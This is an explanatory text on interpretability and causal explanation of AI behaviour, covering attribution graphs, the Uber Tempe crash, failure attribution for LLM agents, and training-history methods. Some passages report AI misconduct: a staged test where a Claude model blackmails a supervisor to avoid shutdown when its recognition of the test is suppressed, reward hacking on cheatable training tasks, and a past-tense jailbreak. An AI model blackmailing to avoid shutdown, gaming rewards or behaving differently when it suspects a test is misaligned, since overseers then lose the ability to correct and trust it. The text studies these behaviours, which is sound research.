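Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. A pruned graph still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the diagram readable, which lost more detail.

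The method also leaves out the causes of the model's attention. To keep the arithmetic simple, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed as it was on the prompt being studied, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In one of their examples, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" seems to contribute almost nothing, but they suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. On many other prompts, the reason for the attention is what one would want to know.

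So for roughly three prompts in four, anyone explaining an AI's decision honestly in 2025 would have had to leave steps in the middle unexplained. That is still better than inventing a reason, as GPT-4 did for the lighthouse.

### Work in 2026

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens to get a more selective view. It identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing, whether or not it does so. They built it by measuring how changes in the model's internal state affect its later outputs and averaging those effects over many texts.

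In an experiment described in The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, researchers replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, and its answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The fact that one swap correctly changed all four answers is good evidence that many later steps use the same representation.

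However, much of the processing does not depend on these concepts. When the researchers suppressed them during a test on a Spanish text, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish but identified the language as French. An account based on the lens would therefore cover the deliberate steps but miss the routine ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version of the lens that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

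An intervention can also show that a plausible explanation accounts for only a few cases. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails and has an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. The lens showed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, which suggests that it behaved well because it recognised a test. When those concepts were removed, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, according to a result the blogger thezvi quotes in *No Space Like J-Space*. Recognising the test therefore made the difference in about 7% of runs. In most of the others, the model still declined and gave ethical reasons. The true share could be higher because, as thezvi suspects, some recognition may have survived the removal.

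Other researchers have returned to the neurons themselves. If people can interpret neurons directly, they do not need a substitute model, which removes a major source of doubt about the graphs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with him at the research company Goodfire, also found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely and their activity can be predicted. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judges the work solid but in some ways overstated, because the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from an earlier project.

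Even if a model's neurons are interpretable, an explanation based on them may be long. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off to find which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many before the model got the fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. In such a case, the simple counterfactual test fails for each neuron alone. Halpern's definition could still treat a group of them as the cause, but a narrator would do better to describe what the neurons have in common than to list them.

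The large laboratories have meanwhile scaled back their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from seeking a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now favoured work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have done unwanted things that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the context drove its decision. Those are the first two links in Jacovi and colleagues' scheme, and an investigator can look for them in a single case without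 a complete account of the model.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a snapshot of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry information about the activity. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description of a snapshot covers what is represented at that moment, not what caused the representation or what effect it has.

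### Whether a fixed computation has a story

Even a complete trace might not count as a narrative. A trained model's weights stay the same from one use to the next, so if someone enters the Dallas prompt again, the same features become active in the same order. (Chat programs often vary their answers, but mainly because they pick each word at random from the probabilities the model calculates.) On this view, the steps from Dallas to Austin are a mechanism, like the salt that always dissolves in the same way, and the account contains no real before and after. The account also fails Roth's test, since every step could be written as an equation.

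The opposing view is that a mechanism covers everything a model could do, while a person who asks about one answer wants to know what the model did that time. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. An obstacle is that this description would include many connections that do no useful work. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found that their graphs for single prompts were often easier to interpret than the connections as a whole. To explain one answer, we have to know which routes were active that time, and their activity took place on a particular computer at a particular moment.

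The opposing view is right about the events. A run is a particular occurrence even if an identical one could follow it, just as a radiator bursting on Monday is a particular event even if another bursts on Tuesday. The events in a language model also have a real order, unlike the invented sequence in Cedro and Martens's text, where a model "start[s] by looking at" the loan amount. A language model's layers run one after another, and the Texas features became active before those for "Austin". The order is only partial, because the shortcut from Dallas ran alongside the longer route. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated, so a story that puts the events in a single line will usually simplify them.

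In their study of rhymes, they could even establish when a step took place. They asked the model for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. Replacing them at that point changed the rhyme, while the same replacement at other points had no effect. (They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.)

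A series of particular events in a real order is a causal chain, but Farrell counts it as a narrative explanation only if the outcome has an unstable relation to the first relevant cause. If someone asks why the prompt produced "Austin", the first relevant cause is the prompt, and the relation is very stable because the same words would produce the same answer on any day. The steps from Dallas to Austin are therefore an ordinary causal explanation, though one that is easiest to follow in order.

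The car crash is different. Debris on a camera rarely makes a car crash into a wall. It did here because the software misidentified a 20 km/h sign and there was a bump further along the road, so an account has to include the sign and the bump to make the crash understandable. The software's computation is one link in that story, as the lender's formula is in the story of the merged file.

Some accounts of a single computation seem to meet Farrell's condition. Suppose someone asks why a model labelled a picture as a carnivore, and the trace leads back to blades of grass. Most pictures containing grass don't get that label. The grass mattered here because its angle activated the whiskers concept, which the model then relied on. Someone told only about the grass will be baffled, and needs to hear about the whiskers concept as much as the refused applicant needs to hear about the merger.

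## Causal chains across a system's actions

The software in a self-driving car runs many times a second, and each action changes the situation it handles next. If the car does not slow down for an obstacle now, it will be closer to the obstacle at the next sensor reading. Earlier steps also affect later ones in programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. In either case, an explanation of the outcome has to connect the steps, and investigators can often check the connections against logs.

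### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data, videos and phone records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

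The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
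| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it did not use her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a label lasted long enough to build a new record of positions, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would follow that lane. It could have predicted her crossing only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, because it would then have used her observed speed.

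Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before it hit her, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits. One second later, it had 28 metres left and needed about 41. The car therefore lost the chance to stop within the limits during that second, before the software registered any emergency. At the start of that second, the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

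At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past the woman on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it gave the operator no warning during that second. After the delay, the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

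The earlier predictions matter more than the one-second delay. By the same calculation, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if the software had started to brake at 1.2 seconds, within the same limits.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displays information from the driving software, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction near the time of the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

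Several decisions at Uber had left the car dependent on this one person. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and their braking commands could conflict. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely watched video from the camera facing the operator.

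Investigators had some evidence of what would have happened with different braking or software. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber ran a later version of its software on the same scene, and it braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This version kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's simulation shows that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but not which of them was needed.

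The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, among other things, as contributing factors. The counterfactual test alone does not support that ranking, since either an attentive operator or a working Volvo braking system would probably have saved the woman. The question an account answers determines which of these facts it should put first.

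The crash meets Farrell's condition for a narrative explanation. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Such crossings hardly ever led to a death, so nobody can understand this death without knowing about the labels, the phone and the disabled brakes.

### What feature scores would have shown

If an engineer had calculated feature scores for the label "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, the scores might have shown that measurements of the wheels and frame counted in favour of it. The label is understandable, because the woman was pushing a bicycle.

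The scores could also have helped explain why the software did not label her a "pedestrian", which NTSB leaves unclear. In one passage, NTSB attributes this to her being away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it writes that the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. If the distance to a crosswalk was an input to the classifier, that input's score would have shown whether her location counted against the label.

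But the scores for one label would not have shown that the software dropped her earlier positions when the label changed. Even a set of scores for every label would have missed that rule, because it operated between classifications. Scores for the predicted path might have given a hint, since the missing positions could not have contributed to the prediction. They would still not have led anyone to the phone or to the decision to switch off the Volvo's brakes.

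### Chains from actions to goals

Some researchers build causal chains into their explanation methods. Their work mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to answer "why?" and "why not?" questions about such an agent.

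They use an action influence model, which consists of variables and equations like Halpern's causal models, except that each equation belongs to a particular action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes the model as a set of causal models, one for each action. In the war game StarCraft II, for example, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains soldiers.

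The method works as follows:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which.
2. A program fits the equations to records of the agent's play during training.
3. To explain an action, the program follows the chain from that action to the reward and reports the beginning and the end.
4. To explain why the agent did not do something else, it follows the chains for both actions and reports where they differ.

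In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and a player asks why it did not build barracks. The agent has one depot, but in the model's best case for building barracks it would have three. The program outputs the explanation that it is better to build a depot now to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Participants watched clips of the game and could ask about the agent's actions. They then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

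| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |

The causal chain did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of variables. The gain is modest, since a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8. The more detailed chain was not significantly better than no explanation, and none of the explanations significantly increased trust.

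A more serious limitation is that the equations describe the game and not the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the method, points out that the answers therefore show why an action is sensible, not what led the agent to take it. In Norris and colleagues' terms, the answers justify a choice instead of stating its cause. The agent might build depots for another reason, such as a habit left over from training, and the answer would be the same.

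The extended method comes from a study of how people explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations, and they often mentioned a later action that the current one made possible. One wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For instance, water from a storm enables ice to form the next day, and the ice causes someone to slip and have an accident.

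To include such links, the method adds a program that predicts which later action the present one will enable. It also trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, and takes the reasons for an action from the tree. For example, the explanation might be that the agent has fewer soldiers than the best number, 18, and is training more to make an attack possible. The tree predicted the agent's next action correctly 97% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68% of the time for a simulated walking robot. In the remaining cases, the tree would have chosen a different action, so its reasons are very unlikely to be the agent's.

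In one task of a test with 90 people, participants had to work with the agent to build something. They chose correctly 81% of the time with the extended explanations, 50% with the original causal chains and 46% with no explanation. In the other two tasks, the differences between the two kinds of explanation could have been due to chance.

All these answers explain an action by the goal it serves. A narrative explanation would follow the same links backward, from an event to the earlier actions that made it possible. If someone asks how the agent was able to attack in the tenth minute of a particular game, the answer is that it built barracks in the third minute and trained soldiers from then on. A reader can check each of these events in the game's log.

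### The step that decided a failed run

Language-model agents search files, send emails, issue refunds and write code, and their logs record each action and its result. When a run fails, an engineer wants to know which step caused the failure. The failure often becomes visible long after the mistake, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the final symptom, such as a wrong answer, from the error that led to it.

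Suppose an agent has to compensate a customer for a late delivery, and the shop allows only one refund per order:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the customer under a misspelled name and finds nothing |
| 2 | Searches again with the correct name and finds the order |
| 3 | Opens last year's refund policy instead of the current one |
| 4 | Refunds 10 euros instead of 15 |
| 5 | Tells the customer that the case is closed |

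The misspelling is the first error, but it did no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the actual run, and let τ(*t*) be the run with the error at step *t* corrected. The error is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*t*)) = 0

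If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Correcting either step 3 or step 4 would have saved the refund, so the answer is step 3.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. That is step 4, because the agent can still find the current policy until the money goes out. An engineer who wants to prevent such failures needs to know both what went wrong (step 3) and the last moment at which a check would have helped (step 4). Similarly, in Tempe, the software made wrong predictions for more than two seconds before it lost the chance to stop within its limits.

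The definition by Zhang and colleagues is flawed because it assumes that someone also corrects the later actions after the first correction. Taken literally, this makes even the misspelling decisive, since a run without mistakes from step 1 onwards would succeed. The test is informative only if the same agent continues by itself after the correction. The agent would then probably open the old policy again, so the misspelling would no longer count as decisive.

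### Benchmarks based on labels

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models then tried to find the same errors from the logs. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

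Later methods have reached higher scores on such benchmarks, but a high score can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in ALFAgent, a benchmark whose makers insert an error into each run. The log contains no reasoning after the error, so picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

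Many failures may not have a decisive step in the strict sense. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failed runs for the earliest action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. In those runs, the labels mark the point where it gave up, which is by definition at or near the end. Where they could confirm a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

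The other failures also have causes. Giving up is an omission, and omissions can be causes. The Tempe operator's failure to watch the road did not make a collision inevitable until the last seconds, but she probably would have prevented it by looking up. Similarly, the useful test for an agent that stops too early is whether it would have succeeded if it had continued.

### Testing a diagnosis by replay

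Engineers can run this test if they can restore the situation before a given step. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated office of an online shop to do this. A program repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the log exactly. It then takes a different action at that step, and the original agent continues without further help.

The agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore repeat its original action at the same step as a control, and run each version five times:

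causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The control is necessary. When they restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent paid a customer the right refunds but did not send a complete email about them. Thirteen language models read the log, and each proposed one change. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in 43 of 45 runs, compared with one in five when it sent its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead blamed a refund at step 42 and changed the amount. The agent never succeeded with the new amount, though it had succeeded in three of five runs from that step with the original. Claude Fable 5.1 had the agent look up an order at step 34, and the agent then succeeded in three of five runs instead of none. With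 so few runs, a difference like that could easily be luck.

Over 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair at 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest score was 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Every model left the same five failures unrepaired. By October 2026, the best models could propose a change that fixed a failed run about half the time. This is far better than the accuracy of 2025 suggests, although the tasks and the measure differ.

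Agreement with other models was a poor substitute for this test. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but came eighth in causal repair. *VERSE* (2026), which also replays runs, reports that reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened.

Hindsight may help too. Canale and Soulis had four of the models watch the same runs as they happened and allowed each model to change one action. Like Danto's chronicler, the models had no information about how the runs would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points, much lower than the 45.2 it scored when it read the finished log. For the other three, the difference was small enough to be chance.

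### A repair is not always the cause

A successful repair shows that the outcome depended on what the agent did at that step, but not that the original action was the mistake. In 17 of the failures, the agent had never opened an image that contained information it needed. A model could repair such a run by making the agent open the image at any convenient moment, and two models that cannot process images did well on tasks of this kind. "The agent never opened the image" is a good explanation of the failure, but "the agent sent an email at step 20", where the repair happened to go, is not. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective change doesn't have to be made at the earliest cause.

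Replay also has trouble when several steps matter together. If an agent misreads both the price and the quantity of an order, the run will still fail if only one of them is corrected. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the credit among such steps. It also measures a step's effect by having the agent choose its action again at that step, instead of supplying a better one. The shares can show which steps are worth examining but, like the equal scores for the camera and the radar, they do not show whether one error alone would have caused the failure.

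Replay requires restoring the original situation. This is feasible for coding tasks, where *VERSE* starts each replay from a fresh copy of the original code and counts a repair only if it works a second time. But once an agent has emailed real customers, nobody can undo their reading of the message. Volvo and Uber could not recreate the woman's actual crossing in Tempe, so they simulated it. Their results support claims about the crash only to the extent that the simulations matched the road, the sensors and her movements.

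## How training history explains behaviour

An engineer who replays a failed run can find out which step to change, but not why the agent tends to make that mistake. Suppose an agent that handles refunds opens last year's policy in most of its runs. It had this habit before those runs began, so she won't find the cause in their logs. She has to look at the training of the language model behind the agent.

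Training is also a series of particular events. A model processes certain texts in a certain order, and its weights change slightly after each batch. When a model acquires a habit, that is therefore a particular event too, even if it takes weeks, and someone can try to explain it by the events that led to it.

### The case for studying development

Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023, in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, that people easily misread a finished network if they ignore how it developed. She starts with cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird raising a cuckoo's chick was showing Christian hospitality. Someone who considers how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved will see the bird as a dupe. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

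1. People readily find a purpose for any pattern they notice.
2. Training leaves patterns in a network that do no work. Some were useful early on and lost their function, like the human tailbone, and others were side effects from the start.
3. Tests on the finished network don't reliably separate these from the patterns that matter. Researchers can often make only small changes to a few units, and even those can put the network into a state it never encountered in training, where it may behave erratically.
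4. The way a pattern developed is further evidence of what it does.
5. So researchers should also examine the network at earlier stages of its training.

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits this argument. Researchers once hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to only one class of output, but these selective neurons turned out to make a network perform worse. A later study explained their presence as a leftover from early training.

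Saphra co-wrote this position paper, which extends her argument to the whole field. It accuses developers of a "fix it in post" mentality, a phrase from film-making for leaving mistakes to be corrected in editing. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased. Biderman and colleagues point out that safety training can be just as superficial, since some models refuse a harmful request but comply when a user rewrites it in the past tense. They conclude that a science of AI has to explain why training produces the behaviour it does. They would judge its progress by whether developers can predict the results of training, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties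 they want.

They want a general theory that applies to any model a training process might produce, which puts them closer to Hempel than to a historian. They also consider the question "why did the model do X on input Y?" fundamentally limited as science and useful mainly to companies. But it also matters to a refused applicant, who is asking exactly this kind of question. A history of one model is a more modest goal, requiring only the events that made a difference in that model's training and evidence that they did.

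### If only the present weights matter

There is a simple objection to all this. A trained model carries nothing over from its training except its weights. If an engineer copied the same weights into a second computer, the copy would behave exactly like the original, although nobody had ever trained it there. In terms of probability:

Pr(output | input, weights, history) = Pr(output | input, weights)

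Once someone knows the input and the weights, the training history doesn't make any output more or less likely, so by Farrell's first standard it would add nothing to the explanation.

The equation is correct, and it limits what Saphra can claim. Whether a neuron contributes to the network's behaviour now is a fact about the present network, and the neuron's past can only be evidence about that fact. Saphra accepts much of this, and writes that causal claims require interventions and that researchers can make some simple claims about a trained model without studying its development.

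But the lender's formula also leaves out how a debt got onto a file, and the applicant still needed to hear about the merger. Similarly, a model's weights explain its output but not why the model has those weights. The reason matters to a developer who is about to train another model. She may be able to suppress a habit in the current model by editing its weights, but if the training process caused the habit, the next model will probably acquire it too.

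### Saved copies of a model

The easiest evidence to collect comes from checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model at particular moments of its training. Researchers use them like this:

1. They give every checkpoint the same test and note when the behaviour appears.
2. They look for parts of the network that changed at about the same time.
3. They disable those parts in each checkpoint and repeat the test.

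*How a model got its weights* describes a study of this kind, in which Trott and a colleague examined how language models learn to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb". The models began to do this around the thousandth training step. As the ability developed in the smallest model, two attention heads in one layer began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. When the researchers disabled heads of this kind, performance fell in later checkpoints but not in the earliest ones, where the model didn't yet have the ability.

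The first two steps produce only a chronicle, like the list of discoveries about the atom. The third adds a causal link from the heads to the ability, but only a partial one here, because the models kept some of the ability and larger models had other heads that could do the same job. The checkpoints also don't show what in the training data led the heads to form.

### Training again with one change

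Researchers can test whether an event in training made a difference by training a second model in the same way except for that event. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports an example from a team led by Chloe Li. One model first read documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values. An identical model read documents that attributed them to affordability. The researchers then trained both models on the same statements of these preferences. The first model went on to favour pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

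Both models were trained on the same statements about cheese, so the earlier documents can account for the difference between them, unless the two runs differed by chance. The researchers could check this by repeating the runs. The experiment also provides a contrastive explanation, because it shows why the first model became patriotic rather than thrifty.

Training a large model twice is expensive, so developers often repeat only the last stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with 80 training tasks that models had cheated on or could have. A model trained on these tasks took harmful actions in simulations to get high scores. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several released models. This is good evidence that the extra training changed its behaviour, though a model given the same amount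 of training on repaired versions of the tasks would be a closer comparison.

Anthropic has also come close to replaying training itself. In February 2026, a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. To correct the model, the company discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, changed the tasks and continued. To test whether the original tasks had caused the habit, it would also have had to continue from the same checkpoint with those tasks and see whether the habit came back.

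### The influence of one training example

The same counterfactual can apply to a single text among billions. Let *B* be a measure of some behaviour, such as how often a model mentions goblins, and let *z* be one training example. Then

influence of *z* = *B*(trained without *z*) − *B*(trained with *z*)

If the model mentions goblins in 3% of its answers, but would do so in 2% if trained without a certain fairy tale, the tale's influence is −1 percentage point. The negative sign means that removing the tale makes the mentions less frequent, so the tale had made them more frequent. Because training involves chance, researchers average the influence over several runs.

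*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that an estimate of a training example's influence means little until someone has specified the behaviour, the change to the example and the method of retraining. Changing any of these changes the counterfactual question, and may change how the same examples rank in importance.

Biderman and colleagues note that data a model sees late in training tends to influence it more. Some methods estimate a text's influence as if the data were shuffled and the model trained again, while others keep the actual run fixed. As an invented example, suppose that training has ten stages, and that a text strengthens a habit by 6 points if it comes in the last stage and by 1 point in any other. Averaged over all ten positions, its effect is 1.5 points. If the text actually came last, its effect in that run was 6 points. The average is useful for deciding which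 texts to include next time, but a history of this model should use the 6. Shapley scores have the same limitation as the average.

Researchers can't retrain a large model once for every example, so they estimate the effect of removing one with influence functions, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Many methods then add up individual scores to get the influence of a group. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this ignores interactions and can overcount near-duplicates. Removing examples one at a time can instead undercount duplicates. If two copies of a text are each enough to produce a habit, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a score of 0.

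An estimate of influence therefore identifies a training example that may belong in the history, and researchers can test the estimate by retraining the model without that example. Even a correct estimate doesn't show what the model learned from the example, and readers may guess wrong, as they might with the picture of the tiger.

### Phases that every model goes through

Some developments in training can be explained without a detailed history. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained language models with three network architectures, using six seeds for each to vary random choices such as the starting weights. They saved 73 checkpoints per run, for a total of 1,314, and added about a hundred from existing models.

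They compared the probability that each checkpoint gave to a word with much simpler predictions, including the word's overall frequency and n-gram probabilities, which come from counting short sequences of words. For instance, a 2-gram model estimates the probability of "tree" after "apple" by dividing the number of times "apple tree" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "apple" does. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words.

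All the models went through the same three phases:

1. Their predictions came to follow word frequency, so common words got high probabilities almost regardless of context.
2. The effect of frequency fell and the effect of 5-gram probability rose.
3. Both changes slowed down and began to level off.

Word frequency, 5-gram probability and a measure of how close a word is in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. The phases came at different times in different models, but in the same order across models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and across two sets of training data.

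The details of a particular model's training run don't help explain why it relied on word frequency early on, because it would have done so with another seed or architecture. In Sterelny's terms, this is a robust process. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the decisive factor. Trott offers the plausible reason that a model which knows nothing else about language does best by giving high probabilities to common words. This is an ordinary causal explanation of a type of event, and it covers every model in the study.

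However, the new models were small, and each was trained on only about two billion tokens. The measure also averages over tens of thousands of ordinary words, so two models could agree closely on those and still respond differently to an unusual request.

### When the seed makes a difference

Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the finished classifiers fell into clusters, with those in one cluster coping better with new kinds of text than those in another. From the finished models alone, the researchers could not tell whether some runs were stuck in the worse cluster or were just slow and would have reached the better one with more training. They looked at several checkpoints and found that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

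Anyone who wants to explain why one of these classifiers copes badly with new text needs to know what happened in its training run. A researcher who averages over seeds treats the details of individual runs as noise, which is sensible if she wants to know what training usually does.

Seeds do not always matter this much. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), four small language models with different starting weights developed a very similar internal organisation. Trott describes a study in which models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, though this last change was weaker in the smallest models.

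Comparing training runs with different random seeds is a practical way to find out whether an outcome depended on chance in one run. But if all the runs share the same data and rewards, a habit could appear with every seed and still depend entirely on one badly chosen reward.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward of this kind seems to have caused an odd habit in OpenAI's models, which the company investigated in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and the increase was larger still with GPT-5.4.

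At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "Nerdy". This setting used a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, to ask for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many as an average answer without that setting. OpenAI also compared answers to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. People who chose Nerdy may also have talked about fantasy more often, but that would not explain why the reward scored answers to the same task differently.

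The model received this reward only when it had the Nerdy prompt, yet the habit also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to the habit spreading during training and to the company then reusing some of the model's answers as examples for further training. The table separates what OpenAI measured from what it inferred.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured answers with creature words. | Scores for different answers to the same task | Measured |
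| The reward made the model use these words more with the Nerdy prompt. | Mentions rose during this training. | Inferred |
| The habit spread to answers without the prompt. | Mentions there rose by nearly the same proportion. | Inferred |
| Answers with creature words got into later training data. | A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many. | Measured |
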